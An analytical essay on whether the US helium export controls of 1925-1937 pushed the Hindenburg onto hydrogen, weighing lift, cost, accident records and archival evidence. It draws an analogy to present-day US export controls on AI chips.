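# The American helium embargo, hydrogen Zeppelins and AI chips: can export controls on a safer input make a technology safer?

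## What a safer input is, and how export controls work

Between the two world wars, the United States held almost all the world's helium and restricted its export. Helium lifts airships and does not burn. German airships flew on hydrogen, which lifts better but burns readily. On 6 May 1937 the largest of them, the Hindenburg, caught fire while landing at Lakehurst, New Jersey. Thirty-six people died: 13 passengers, 22 crew members and one worker on the ground.

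Popular accounts usually present these facts as cause and effect. Klein (2012), in *The Hindenburg Disaster*, writes that Hugo Eckener, the head of the Zeppelin company, wanted helium for the ship and that an American export ban led to a redesign for hydrogen. *US helium export ban and the Hindenburg disaster*, a blog post from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy institute, tells the same story as an early case of the geopolitics of critical minerals. As a policy lesson, the story implies that a government that withholds the safer version of something gets the dangerous version instead.

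The U.S. Congress (1925) had required the President's permission for helium exports but did not ban them. The New Zealand Herald's *Use of Helium* (1937) reported what American officials said two days after the fire. They said their government had originally been willing to supply the Hindenburg, but the German designers had declined because helium cost too much and lifted too little. These officials had an obvious reason to deflect blame. Time's *Oh, the Humanity!* calls the lack of helium "the real cause" of the disaster, but also says that Presidents Hoover and Roosevelt had been willing to sell it and that price, lost payload and "covert political opposition" stood in the way.

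The question matters outside aviation history because the United States has restricted exports of the chips used for advanced artificial intelligence since 2022. Cutting off a buyer might lead it to build something more dangerous, whereas selling to it with conditions might let the supplier make what it builds safer.

### Airships, lifting gases and AI chips

A rigid airship has a framework of girders under a fabric skin, unlike a blimp, which keeps its shape by the pressure of the gas inside. Large bags of lifting gas hang inside the frame. The gas weighs less than the air it displaces, and the difference is the total weight it can lift, including the ship's own structure. In practice the gas is hydrogen or helium. Helium was less buoyant and more expensive than hydrogen, but it did not burn and so was safer, according to The Henry Ford, a museum in Michigan.

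Airships lose gas in use, so an airship line needs regular deliveries. Crews typically set off with the gas bags about 95 per cent full, because the gas expands as the ship climbs and the pressure outside falls. Once the bags are full, the captain must either stop climbing or release gas. Crews also release gas to land, and some escapes through the fabric.

A safer input is a material, component or service that makes a technology less dangerous when it replaces another that does the same job, as helium does when it replaces hydrogen in an airship. A fire extinguisher also makes an airship safer, but it isn't a safer input because it doesn't replace anything. The safer input may cost more or work less well than the one it replaces; helium, for example, provides less lift than hydrogen. The substitute is what the buyer uses if the supplier refuses to sell the safer input or sets terms the buyer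 will not accept. The Zeppelin company's substitute was hydrogen, which any industrial country could make.

An AI chip, such as Nvidia's H200 or one of Huawei's Ascend series, is a processor built for training and running large AI models. Training a model means adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, until the model performs well on examples. Running it means using the finished parameters to produce answers. Both consist mainly of an enormous number of simple calculations, and AI chips do many of them at once. American regulators rate the chips mainly by how fast they calculate and how fast they move data to and from memory. Compute is the amount of calculation available for training or running AI models, and developers get more of it by linking thousands of chips in a data centre.

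Chipmakers also use helium to control the temperature of silicon wafers. Scientific American's *The AI boom is dangerously dependent on helium* describes how the closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 cut off about a third of the commercial supply. Shortages of a raw material are a separate issue from whether export controls can make a technology safer.

### How a licence works

An export control is a law that requires government permission, called a licence, before certain goods, software or knowledge can leave a country. Most exports do not need a licence. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security regulates exports of commercial goods that also have military uses. Whether such a product needs a licence depends on its technical characteristics, where it is going, who will receive it and how they will use it.

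The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial* sets out the procedure. When an exporter applies, the bureau reviews the item, its intended use, the reliability of every party to the deal and any intelligence about them. Officials may check the recipient before deciding, and they take into account whether a foreign government has blocked the check. Within nine days, the bureau must act on the application or refer it to other departments, mainly Defense, Energy and State. Those departments have 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. If they disagree, the case can go through a series of committees and ultimately to the President. The whole process is limited to 90 days, excluding time spent on some checks and on negotiating conditions.

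A licence covers only the items, uses and parties named in the application. A false statement makes it void from the day of issue, and the bureau can revoke any licence, in whole or in part, without notice.

The bureau also announces in advance how it is likely to decide license applications. Under a "presumption of denial" it will probably refuse a license, while under "case-by-case" review it may grant or refuse one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 and less advanced chips from presumed denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China, if exporters meet a list of conditions.

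Denial means refusing to export an input, either to everyone or to a particular buyer. Conditional supply means exporting it on terms about how the buyer builds with it, uses it, replenishes it or opens it to inspection. A denial leaves the buyer free to do anything that does not require the input, so it can affect safety only through what the buyer does next. Under conditional supply, the exporter can require safety measures directly, but the conditions often concern other things. The H200 conditions, for example, cover American customers' access to chips, the chips' performance and who may use them, rather than how a buyer tests its AI models.

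Within three weeks of the fire, Roosevelt (1937), in *Recommendation on a Policy for Helium Export*, endorsed a scheme of this kind for helium. Five members of his cabinet had proposed letting commercial airships on American routes fill up in the United States. Exports would be limited to the amount the Army and Navy estimated each ship needed for topping up abroad, so that no foreign country could build up a militarily important reserve. The cabinet members wrote that cutting off the supply in a crisis "would ground all ships in a very short time", because airships lose helium so quickly.

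That threat works only for a consumable input, which the buyer must keep replenishing, such as the helium in an airship. AI chips are durable. If the US government revokes an export licence, it can stop the next shipment, but the chips already in a Chinese data centre keep working. The supplier can regain some control by keeping the chips at home and renting out their use over the internet, since it can end a rental. It can also try to build into the chip a function that needs the supplier's continuing consent.

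### Four conditions

A control on an input can steer a technology toward safety if four things hold:

1. The input really lowers the danger.
2. The buyer has no good substitute.
3. The supplier can check the terms.
4. Buyer and supplier both keep to the terms.

It is hard to judge whether an input makes a technology safer, because the technology can be deadly in more than one way. The comparison should cover the danger of the whole machine with each input, as its operators would really use it. Helium removes the risk of a hydrogen fire but does nothing about storms. The deadliest airship crash on record, as Klein points out, was the loss of the helium-filled USS Akron in bad weather in 1933. According to the 1937 dispatch in the New Zealand Herald, the Hindenburg's designers held that hydrogen was just as safe in practice, because a hydrogen ship handled more easily and could steer clear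 of storms. That argument was convenient for people who had already chosen hydrogen, but they were right to compare the overall danger of the ship with each gas.

The common account of the Hindenburg depends mostly on the condition about substitutes. If a government refuses to export a safer input, a buyer with a workable but more dangerous substitute can keep using the technology, which then becomes more dangerous. Without such a substitute, the technology shrinks or stops, and there are fewer accidents because it is used less. The Hindenburg account therefore assumes that hydrogen worked well enough to keep the Germans flying, but was dangerous enough to kill them. The quality of the substitute matters even more when a government supplies the safer input on conditions, because the buyer can reject those conditions and use the substitute instead. A supplier can therefore demand less when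 the substitute is better.

American law already partly accounts for this. The bureau reviews some applications for chips and chipmaking equipment case by case when a foreign product outside the controls performs the same function. Controls may be ineffective if buyers can get the goods from foreign sources, according to *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress. Substitutes also get better or worse over time, sometimes very suddenly. Eckener had been flying paying passengers on hydrogen for years, but after reading the reports from Lakehurst he announced, as Time quoted him, "There must be no more flying with hydrogen." The gas was the same, but he no longer considered it acceptable for carrying passengers.

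How easily an export term can be checked depends on what it covers. The cabinet's helium plan relied on officials being able to estimate roughly how much gas a ship of known size would lose, so an order well above that amount would look suspicious. A laboratory can likewise measure a chip's speed before it leaves the country. It is much harder to verify from abroad what a buyer calculates with the chip a year later, or whom the buyer lets use it over a network. Safety terms tend to be harder to check because they concern conduct after delivery.

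The last condition binds the supplier as well as the buyer. The drafters of the 1937 plan worried almost entirely that a buyer would break its word by passing the input to an army. But the buyer also has to redesign its product around the input, at its own expense, and will hesitate if the supplier may stop selling. In 1938 Interior Secretary Harold Ickes held up a shipment of helium for Germany that the National Munitions Control Board had already approved, as Time reported that year. Buyers of chips have the same reason for caution, and an offer to sell does not necessarily remove it. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, judge that H200 sales ease Chinese firms' shortage of compute in the short term but do not appear to be altering China's drive to build its own chips and the software around them.

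The four conditions apply only to the claim that a control makes the technology itself less dangerous. A control that meets none of them may still do what its makers wanted. Keeping helium out of foreign military airships was a reason to restrict it regardless of the effect on passenger safety, and keeping compute from a rival's armed forces is a reason to restrict chips regardless of the effect on AI safety.

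### What would be the helium of AI?

The analogy only works if something in AI does the same job as a more dangerous alternative. Three candidates are plausible, and each leads to a different comparison.

One possible safer input for AI is a chip with security mechanisms, which are hardware or software features that prove the chip's location, state or use, or limit what it can do. The Chip Security Act, a bill that was moving through Congress in April 2026, would require companies to verify that their chips stay where the government has authorised them to be, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). Such a chip could replace an ordinary one and let the supplier check that buyers follow its terms, but someone could still train a dangerous model on a chip that reliably reports its location.

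Compute itself is another candidate for a safer input. More of it might let a developer run safety tests that a developer with less compute would skip. But it also lets the developer build more powerful models, whereas helium did not make airships better bombers than hydrogen did.

The third candidate is the American AI model with safeguards, which are measures meant to keep a model from giving dangerous help or being turned against its user. Its substitute may be an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. This candidate is the most like helium, since two models can do the same work with different degrees of danger, but the fit depends on how well the safeguards hold and how good the freely available alternatives are. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an international assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that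 skilled attackers who get ten attempts still break through safeguards about half the time. It also put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. According to IISD's summary, *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* (2026), the following year's edition adds that misuse of open-weight models is especially hard to prevent and trace. A user whom an American company turns away may therefore lose little ability by switching to an open-weight model, and may lose either a good deal of protection or only a little.

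## Lift, payload and accidents: how much safety helium gave an airship

Helium is about twice as heavy as hydrogen, yet it lifts nearly as well, because both are so much lighter than air. Embry-Riddle's *Airships, Blimps, & Aerostats*, a textbook chapter from an American aeronautical university, gives the formula for lift. Stated as the mass a gas can hold up, it is:

lift = (density of air − density of gas) × volume

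At sea level and 15 °C, a cubic metre of air weighs about 1.225 kg, a cubic metre of hydrogen 0.085 kg and a cubic metre of helium 0.169 kg. Each cubic metre of hydrogen therefore holds up 1.140 kg, and each cubic metre of helium 1.056 kg. The Hindenburg had room for roughly 200,000 cubic metres:

- Hydrogen: 200,000 × 1.140 kg = 228 tonnes
- Helium: 200,000 × 1.056 kg = 211 tonnes

The difference is about 17 tonnes, or 7.4 per cent of the lift. It is a larger share of the payload, because an airship has to lift its own weight before it can carry paying passengers or freight.

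*A Comparative Digest of the Investigations and Findings* (Knight, 1938) reprints the American and German inquiries into the Hindenburg fire, including the ship's weights. At its normal filling, a little short of full, the ship could lift about 214.5 tonnes. The ship itself, its equipment and its fuel weighed 195.5 tonnes, which left 19 for passengers, mail and freight. Helium would have reduced the total lift by 7.4 per cent, or 15.8 tonnes. With the other weights unchanged, the payload would have fallen from 19 tonnes to about 3, a loss of more than four-fifths. Because total lift was about 11 times the payload, each 1 per cent of lift lost reduced the payload by about 11 per cent.

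A captain could leave some fuel behind instead, but still needed enough to cross the Atlantic. On its last flight, the Hindenburg met headwinds and reached Lakehurst with 8.5 tonnes of fuel left, about half the lift it would have lost with helium.

### Keeping the helium on board

Helium was also expensive. Time reported early in 1938 that the American government would sell it for about 1¼ cents a cubic foot, so filling a ship the Hindenburg's size would cost about $88,000. The magazine expected such a ship to lose 300,000 cubic feet on each crossing, about 4 per cent of its gas, and replacing it to cost at least $6,000 a round trip. With 40 passengers each way, that comes to $75 a passenger. Wonders of World Aviation, a British magazine article of the period, says that helium cost ten times as much as hydrogen. Helium is still much more expensive. Embry-Riddle's chapter gives the cost of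 filling a Goodyear blimp as about $100,000 with helium and $15,000 with hydrogen.

In the early 1920s helium was scarce at any price. Filling the Shenandoah, a US Navy ship and the first rigid airship to use helium, took much of the world's stock. The Navy's next rigid airship, the Los Angeles, could not fly on helium until it borrowed the Shenandoah's. The National Research Council's *The Impact of Selling the Federal Helium Reserve* (2000) records that the first full-scale American plant made 47 million cubic feet between 1921 and 1929, enough to fill the Hindenburg fewer than seven times. By 1938 the shortage had eased. The main plant could make 24 million cubic feet a year, though *Time* put output at 5 million, less than one filling of the Hindenburg.

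Helium's price mattered so much because airship crews were used to releasing gas. An airship gets lighter as it burns fuel, and it rises unless the crew compensates. On a hydrogen ship, they let gas out. The Hindenburg could carry about 65 tonnes of fuel. To offset burning all of it, a helium ship would have to release about 62,000 cubic metres, nearly a third of its gas, at a cost of about $27,000.

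The alternative was to replace the lost weight with water from the engine exhaust. When oil burns, its hydrogen combines with oxygen from the air, so the water produced can weigh as much as the fuel burned. *Measures for Improving the Zeppelin Airships for Long Distance Transportation* (Dürr 1980), a NASA translation of a June 1938 lecture by the Zeppelin company's chief designer, describes the equipment. Water-cooled pipes brought the exhaust down from 450 °C to 50 °C, and an air cooler then took it to within a few degrees of the outside temperature. The condensed water went into tanks as ballast. In trials in cool air, the engineers recovered at least 80 per cent of the fuel's weight. Sulphur in the diesel oil made the water corrosive, so they tried a sulphur-free synthetic fuel made from coal, which had about 10 per cent more hydrogen, and recovered more than 100 per cent on average.

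Dürr also planned to warm the gas before departure. Crews usually leave space in the cells for the gas to expand, which reduces lift. Warm gas fills that space at take-off, then cools and shrinks as the ship climbs, leaving room for the expansion. Wonders of World Aviation gives the planned heating as 3 °C, which expands the gas by about 1 per cent and adds a little over two tonnes of lift at take-off.

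Neither technique needs helium. Dürr wanted water recovery on every future airship, even those filled with hydrogen, because crews would not have to vent flammable gas in flight. Some of the safety in the helium design was therefore available without American permission.

### The redesign of LZ 130

The Hindenburg's sister ship, LZ 130, was nearly complete at the time of the fire, and the company rebuilt it for helium. *The Zeppelin Reborn*, a page from the airship film project ZRS the Movie, quotes an estimate that the water-recovery equipment alone weighed about six tons. That is more than the roughly three tonnes of payload the Hindenburg would have had on helium, so the company also had to make LZ 130 lighter.

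Dürr's lecture lists the weight savings. Stronger and more elastic wire ropes reduced the forces in the main rings and cut their weight by almost 25 per cent. Replacing the walkway through the middle of the hull with a cable under tension saved about 1.8 tonnes. Gas cells made of silk instead of cotton were lighter and absorbed less moisture, which saved three or four tonnes. Wonders of World Aviation puts the total structural weight saving at twenty tons. ZRS the Movie gives 23,582 pounds, a little over half as much, but the two figures may not cover the same changes.

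Even so, the ship would have carried less. According to *LZ-130 Graf Zeppelin*, a history of the ship, planned capacity fell to 40 passengers, against the Hindenburg's 72. Dürr spoke of 50. The loss of capacity is smaller when measured against the Hindenburg as first built. *Hindenburg Statistics* lists 50 berths in 1936 and 72 only in 1937, after the company used hydrogen's spare lift to add cabins. Wonders of World Aviation compares the new ship with the 1936 version, giving 40 passengers and five or six tons of mail and freight on helium, against 50 passengers and ten tons on hydrogen.

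Passengers would have paid more to fly with helium. *Germany Builds New Zeppelin Unshaken by Past Tragedies*, an American newspaper feature on LZ 130, reported a higher fare than the Hindenburg's and attributed it to the smaller payload. Still, a helium liner was a workable product. LZ 130's 40 berths would have held all 36 passengers from the Hindenburg's last flight.

### Accidents with each gas

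Seven large airships account for most of the deaths that writers cite when they compare the two gases.

| Airship and operator | Year | Gas | What happened | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roma, US Army | 1922 | Hydrogen | Lost control, hit power lines and burned | 34 |
| Dixmude, French Navy | 1923 | Hydrogen | Exploded in a storm off Sicily, probably after a lightning strike | About 50 |
| Shenandoah, US Navy | 1925 | Helium | Broke up in a squall over Ohio | 14 |
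| R101, British government | 1930 | Hydrogen | Hit the ground in France in bad weather and burned | 48 |
| Akron, US Navy | 1933 | Helium | Came down in the Atlantic in a storm | 73 |
| Macon, US Navy | 1935 | Helium | Lost its upper fin in gusty weather and came down in the Pacific | 2 |
| Hindenburg, German airline | 1937 | Hydrogen | Caught fire while landing | 36 |

The four hydrogen ships killed about 168 people, or 42 per accident, and the three helium ships killed 89, or 30 per accident. These averages mean very little, because the Akron accounts for 73 of the 89 helium deaths, while its sister ship, the Macon, lost only two men. Both helium ships fell into the sea, but the Macon came down in milder conditions and carried life jackets and rafts, which the Navy had added after the Akron accident. The averages also depend on which ships are counted. Including the British R38, a hydrogen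 ship, would add 44 deaths to the hydrogen total, though its 1921 accident began when its frame broke in the air.

The Hindenburg is the clearest case of what helium would have changed in a hydrogen accident, because nothing else was seriously wrong. Both inquiries whose reports Knight compares concluded that hydrogen had probably leaked from one of two cells near the tail and mixed with air under the outer cover. The ship had been tail-heavy on its approach, so the crew released gas from the forward cells, dropped 1,100 kg of water and sent six men toward the bow. One witness saw the cover flutter where gas may have been escaping.

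The American and German inquiries differed over what lit the mixture. The Americans thought the most likely cause was a brush discharge, a faint flow of electricity from the ship into the charged air. The Germans thought it was more likely a spark between damp patches on the cover and the metal frame, which the landing ropes had connected to the ground. Neither inquiry could prove its explanation, and the Germans did not rule out sabotage. The hull was on the ground about half a minute after the first flames appeared.

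With helium, the same leak would have left the ship tail-heavy and in need of repair. Dürr says the designers spaced the main rings so that any one cell could empty without endangering the ship.

A rival theory is that the painted cover caught fire first. ZRS the Movie argues for it and quotes an investigator named Beyersdorff, who wrote that a non-flammable gas could not stop such a cover from burning. A helium ship could still have had a fire in its skin, fuel or cabins. But the Hindenburg's burning cover lay over some 200,000 cubic metres of hydrogen, whereas the gas under a helium ship's cover would not have burned.

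In the Roma and R101 accidents, the fire came after the crash. Stratostudio's *The end of the airship age*, a short history on a shop's website, says the fire, not the impact, killed the people aboard R101. Helium would not have kept either ship in the air, but more people would probably have survived. When the helium-filled Shenandoah broke up in mid-air, 29 of the 43 men aboard survived, most by riding sections of the hull to the ground. Helium might have kept the Dixmude from exploding, but it would not have protected the ship from the storm.

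Weather and weak structures together account for all three helium losses, and the cost of the gas may have made one of them worse. The Navy had removed eight of the Shenandoah's 18 safety valves to save helium. According to Anton Heinen, a former Zeppelin pilot who had flown the ship, the squall carried it up faster than the remaining valves could release the expanding gas, and the cells burst and damaged the frame. He said he would not have gone up in it without those valves "for a million dollars". The storm might have broken the ship anyway, but when a safer input is too expensive to waste, operators may cut other safety margins to conserve it.

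The table cannot show whether the Hindenburg's designers were right that a hydrogen ship was just as safe because it could steer clear of storms. Bad weather played a part in all three helium losses, but also in the loss of the hydrogen ships Dixmude and R101. The effect of the gas is also hard to separate from that of the operator. Every helium ship in the table belonged to the US Navy, which used its airships for fleet exercises and publicity; the Shenandoah's captain had objected to flying over Ohio in the storm season. The Germans ran a passenger line with the most experienced crews in the world. Three of the Navy's four large helium airships crashed, while the hydrogen-filled Graf Zeppelin, the Hindenburg's predecessor, flew for nine years and retired intact. This does not show that hydrogen is the safer gas. Under current US regulatory guidance, quoted in Embry-Riddle's chapter, hydrogen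 "is not an acceptable lifting gas for use in airships".

### The Zeppelin company's record before 1937

The German record still helps explain why sensible people kept flying with hydrogen. The company's first airline carried passengers between 1910 and 1914 and wrecked several ships, but no passenger died. *Graf Zeppelin Statistics* lists 590 flights, 17,177 hours in the air and 13,110 paying passengers for the Graf Zeppelin, and no passenger died on those flights either. According to the American inquiry, the Hindenburg carried another 2,798 passengers in 1936 without an accident.

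The German inquiry went further and wrote that decades of Zeppelin traffic on hydrogen had passed without accidents. Two of its six members were Eckener and Dürr, who had run the company and designed its ships. The claim can only refer to passenger service, and even there "accidents" means deaths rather than wrecks. Time counted 32 of the 120 Zeppelins built as lost by accident, and another 46 as lost in the First World War.

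Even the passenger record was too short to show that hydrogen was safe. The Graf Zeppelin's 590 flights and the Hindenburg's 55 in 1936 make 645 without a passenger death, but the Hindenburg later burned on its 63rd flight. If the true risk had been one fatal accident in every 215 flights, the chance of completing 645 flights without one would have been (1 − 1/215)^645, or about 5 per cent. The record therefore gave good grounds for thinking that the risk was lower than one in 215, but could not show whether it was one in 500 or one in 50,000.

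## What the records show about the embargo and the Hindenburg, 1925 to 1937

The Zeppelin company's passenger record gave it reasons to stay with hydrogen. American law may also have left it no alternative, depending on what the law allowed and whether the Germans tried to get helium before the fire.

### The Helium Acts of 1925 and 1927

The Helium Act became law on 3 March 1925, nearly eight years before Hitler took office. Congress called helium "a mineral resource pertaining to the national defense" and to commercial aviation in the Act's title. The main aim was to conserve the gas and supply it to the Army, the Navy and other federal agencies. The Secretary of the Interior could buy, lease or condemn land for helium production if buying helium from private producers would cost more, and the government kept the right to extract helium from natural gas on federal land it leased to others.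 The Act does not mention airship safety.

Section 4 required a licence to export helium. An exporter had to apply to the Secretary of the Interior, and the President could give permission if the Secretaries of War, the Navy and the Interior jointly recommended it. Anyone who exported helium without permission risked a fine of up to $5,000, a year in prison, or both. Congress set no deadline for a decision and gave no guidance on which buyers or uses were acceptable. Any one of the three secretaries could block a sale by declining to join the recommendation.

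The export rule hardly changed in 1927, when the U.S. Congress replaced the Secretary of the Interior with the Secretary of Commerce and left the rest of the export section as it was. The House Committee on Military Affairs' *To Amend an Act Authorizing Conservation of Helium Gas, Etc* (1927) explains that the Act named the wrong secretary because the President had moved the Bureau of Mines, which ran the helium plants, from the Interior Department to the Commerce Department. Some popular accounts nonetheless date the embargo to 1927, including the Takshashila Institution's post, which describes a Helium Control Act of that year that "effectively banned" exports.

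The committee also proposed letting the government lease or sell up to 5,000 cubic feet of helium a year for scientific and commercial development, even when it had no surplus. At that rate, filling the Hindenburg would have taken about 1,400 years.

A foreign airline faced another obstacle that most accounts leave out. Section 3 of the 1925 Act allowed the U.S. government to lease its surplus helium only to American citizens and corporations. Even with an export permit, the Zeppelin company would have needed a private seller or, if officials had accepted the arrangement, an American company to lease the gas for it.

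Sometime between 1929 and 1932, when Robert Lamont was Commerce Secretary, Time reported that Walter Girdler of Louisville was the world's only private producer of helium in commercial quantities. The government was his only competitor and his main customer, but Lamont had just promised a Texas senator that it would fill its airships only from its own plants. Girdler therefore had good reason to welcome a German order. But the cabinet members whose letter Roosevelt endorsed in 1937 considered privately produced helium too expensive for commercial airships.

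Well-informed Americans treated the law as a ban. Days after the British airship R101 burned in October 1930, Rear Admiral William Moffett, the head of US naval aviation, proposed offering helium to British and German airships. He urged Congress to repeal the law forbidding exports, according to Papers Past's *American Comment*, a dispatch in New Zealand's digitised newspaper archive. Fred Britten, chairman of the House Naval Affairs Committee, promised a bill. He suggested letting foreign governments build their own plants in the United States, or expanding American production to sell the gas at cost. The Evening Post's *American Realisation* (1930), which reported his promise, also said that the existing law prohibited export.

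Moffett and Britten called for new legislation instead of proposing that the British or Germans apply to the President. This suggests they did not expect an application to succeed, or thought the limits on government sales made it pointless. Moffett died in the crash of the airship Akron in 1933. The U.S. Government Publishing Office's *United States Code* (2011) lists no change to the export section between March 1927 and September 1937, four months after the Hindenburg fire.

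### From LZ 128 to the Hindenburg

After the Graf Zeppelin, the company planned a larger ship, LZ 128, with a gas volume of 165,000 cubic metres. It was to fly on hydrogen, according to *The Development of the Zeppelin Dirigible for Long Distance Transportation* (Ehrle, 1980), a NASA translation of a lecture from the June 1938 meeting where Dürr also spoke. The company abandoned LZ 128 and designed LZ 129, which became the Hindenburg.

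Dürr told the meeting that the R101 accident had created a demand for helium and that, because helium lifts less than hydrogen, the company had to increase the volume to 200,000 cubic metres. Eckener was already interested in helium a month before the crash. Teed (1930) wrote in *A Review of the Helium Question*, published on 1 September, that Eckener had "visualised" its use in airships outside the United States.

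Ehrle made a weaker claim than Dürr, saying only that the new size "left open the possibility" of helium. The figures fit either claim, so the larger volume alone does not prove that the company was committed to helium. To hold up the same total weight as 165,000 cubic metres of hydrogen, a ship needs about 178,000 cubic metres of helium (165,000 × 1.140 ÷ 1.056), which is 8 per cent more. The company added 21 per cent, but the larger hull's heavier frame would have used some of the extra lift, and the change of fuel would have used more. The Graf Zeppelin's engines burned a gas that weighed about as much as air and so needed almost no lift, while the Hindenburg's burned diesel oil, which the ship had to lift.

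Another version of the design would have used both gases, with an inner cell of hydrogen surrounded by helium in each main cell. As the ship burned fuel and grew lighter, the crew could have vented the cheap hydrogen and kept the expensive helium. The arrangement would also have been safer than hydrogen alone, because hydrogen leaking from an inner cell would have mixed with helium instead of air, unless the same damage also tore the outer cell.

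Dürr confirms that the original plan for the Hindenburg had double cells, and says the company built a walkway through the middle of the hull so that the crew could reach the cells' valves. A ship filled with helium alone did not need double cells, so the company could replace the walkway with a cable when it redesigned LZ 130.

ZRS the Movie's page *LZ-129 Evolves* calls it a myth that the company designed the Hindenburg for pure helium. The filmmakers blame the fire on the ship's cover, which gives them a reason to present hydrogen as the natural choice. Dürr's lecture is better evidence on the design and shows that the company took helium seriously. The film page is more useful for its quotations from other writers.

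One of them, Laurie Soffe, described a trial of the double cells in 1934, when the ship's framework was almost complete. Workers installed a pair of nested cells made from old Graf Zeppelin cells and filled both with hydrogen. The trial could show whether the cells fitted and moved properly, but not how two gases of different weights would behave together. Soffe wrote that the results were largely satisfactory but did not convince the men who would fly the ship. They had flown successfully on hydrogen for years and wanted to continue, and their view eventually prevailed. According to ZRS the Movie, engineers also worried that the two gases would fill and shape the cells unequally and strain the frame.

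Some journalists outside Germany missed the change. The page quotes a 1936 photograph caption describing sixteen cells with hydrogen centres enclosed in helium, and an American magazine's prediction that the ship would start on hydrogen and add the helium cells as it entered service. The Hindenburg first flew in March 1936 on hydrogen alone and never carried helium.

### Two explanations for the hydrogen

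In the common account, the Germans designed the Hindenburg for helium and the Americans refused to supply the gas. Dürr is the best witness for this view. He said the company could not complete the ship as planned because helium was "not yet available", so it had to put the ship into service on hydrogen.

His wording leaves it unclear why helium was unavailable. He was speaking in June 1938, while Germany was waiting for an American decision on helium for LZ 130, and it suited the company to emphasise how long it had wanted the gas. He did not mention any refusal in the early 1930s, as he naturally would have if there had been one, but he may have kept quiet to avoid harming the pending request.

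The American historian Henry Cord Meyer cast doubt on the refusal. ZRS the Movie quotes him as finding "no document recording a formal application for helium" by Eckener or any German authority before 6 May 1937, the day of the fire. He also found a "remarkable ambiguity" in how forcefully Eckener had sought helium.

Meyer was well placed to find an application if one had been made. His papers, now at the San Diego Air and Space Museum, cover airship politics and business in Germany, Britain and the United States, according to the museum's *Henry Cord Meyer LTA Collection*. *The Descriptive Finding Guide for the Henry Cord Meyer LTA Collection* lists Foreign Ministry microfilm on the Zeppelin works from 1921 to 1936, and material from the German federal archive in Koblenz. A request from the German government would probably have passed through the Foreign Ministry. Under the 1925 and 1927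 Acts, an application would also have gone to one American secretary, then to two more and the President, so copies or replies should exist in several places.

The search could have missed an informal approach, and there may well have been one, because American officials said after the fire that German designers had turned helium down over its cost and weaker lift. Either the two sides must have discussed helium without anyone filing an application, or the officials invented a German refusal to cover an American one. Both possibilities are consistent with Meyer's finding, which concerns formal applications.

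Other evidence supports the view that the Zeppelin captains preferred hydrogen. Paul Litchfield and Hugh Allen of Goodyear-Zeppelin, the German company's American partner, wrote that the captains wanted to go ahead with hydrogen after 25 years of flying with it. The crews wore felt shoes and jackets without buttons to prevent static electricity, and the builders had connected the metal parts of the ships to prevent sparks. In their account, hydrogen was as safe as helium if the ships were operated carefully. It also lifted more, cost less and "could be made anywhere", and the Germans "did not need to ask the favor of helium from America."

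Litchfield and Allen knew these men, but they were describing the captains' confidence after the event, and the captains were wrong about how safe hydrogen was. Their last point is mainly about supply rather than safety, because a company that makes its own gas does not need a foreign government's permission for each delivery.

Helium also cost much more than hydrogen. In 1937, Time's *Transport* column put its price at more than 30 times that of hydrogen, about three times the ratio given in Wonders of World Aviation. Getting it to Germany would have been hard too, because there was no established way to carry large amounts of helium across the Atlantic, according to ZRS the Movie. It adds that even in the Second World War, the US Navy supplied its blimps in the Mediterranean with helium in steel cylinders that held about 210 cubic feet each. Filling the Hindenburg once would have taken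 about 33,600 of them.

Even if the Hindenburg had topped up with helium in America, it would have needed more in Germany before every return flight. At the rate of loss that Time expected in 1938, it would have reached Germany with about 9 tonnes less lift than it had at Lakehurst, a loss three times the payload it could have carried with helium. A determined buyer could have built the tanks and handling equipment, but there is no sign that the Zeppelin company had begun to do so before the fire.

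### Did the National Munitions Control Board refuse?

In a more specific version of the common account, the designers learned that the National Munitions Control Board would not lift the export ban and had to redesign the Hindenburg for hydrogen before it flew.

This cannot have been a decision under the helium law. The 1925 Act and the 1927 amendment both left the recommendation to three secretaries and the decision to the President, with no role for the Board. Congress created the Board only in August 1935, to oversee the arms trade, after the captains had rejected the double cells.

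The Board gained its power over helium later still, about eighteen months after the Hindenburg's first flight and nearly four months after it burned. In December 1937, the Otago Daily Times' *German Airship* reported that the Board had granted helium to the Zeppelin company under an Act of Congress. In May 1938, according to Papers Past's *Helium Ban*, the White House explained that the Helium Act required the unanimous approval of six board members. That rule cannot have come from the 1925 or 1927 texts, so it must date from the export section's only later amendment before 1938, made on 1 September 1937.

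Later writers may have taken the well-documented dispute over helium for LZ 130 in 1938, moved it back a few years and attached it to the Hindenburg. Some other American official could have refused the company in the early 1930s, but no known document records such a refusal.

### A refusal or a deterrent

Even without a refusal, the law may have deterred the Zeppelin company from applying for helium, since people seldom apply for something they believe they cannot have. If the company followed the newspapers in October 1930, it would have learned that American law prohibited helium exports and that an admiral and a committee chairman wanted to change the law. It could reasonably have waited for Congress to act before asking.

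A refusal should have left an application and a reply in the files, so Meyer's finding is strong evidence against one. It does not show whether the company gave up on helium because of the law or did not much want it, since neither would have left such records.

The company's own decisions are better evidence of how much it wanted helium, because American law did not control them. It planned double cells, which would have used less helium, and built a trial pair, which suggests real interest in helium until at least 1934. But it rejected the cells after the trial had gone fairly well, which suggests that the interest was limited. If the captains had thought hydrogen unacceptable and the law the only obstacle to helium, they would have had reason to keep the double-cell design ready in case the law changed. Instead the company finished the ship without it, and before the 1937 season it used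 hydrogen's spare lift to add cabins, which made a later change to helium harder.

Eckener's behaviour after the fire supports the same conclusion. The Evening Post's *Not for Use in War* (1937) reported from Washington on 27 May that he had asked a Senate subcommittee to let Germany use helium for commercial purposes. He argued that Germany would never again need Zeppelins for war, because they were easy targets for fighter planes, and he denied that helium was impractical for lifting them. The export law had not changed in the three weeks since the fire, but the company had become less willing to keep flying on hydrogen.

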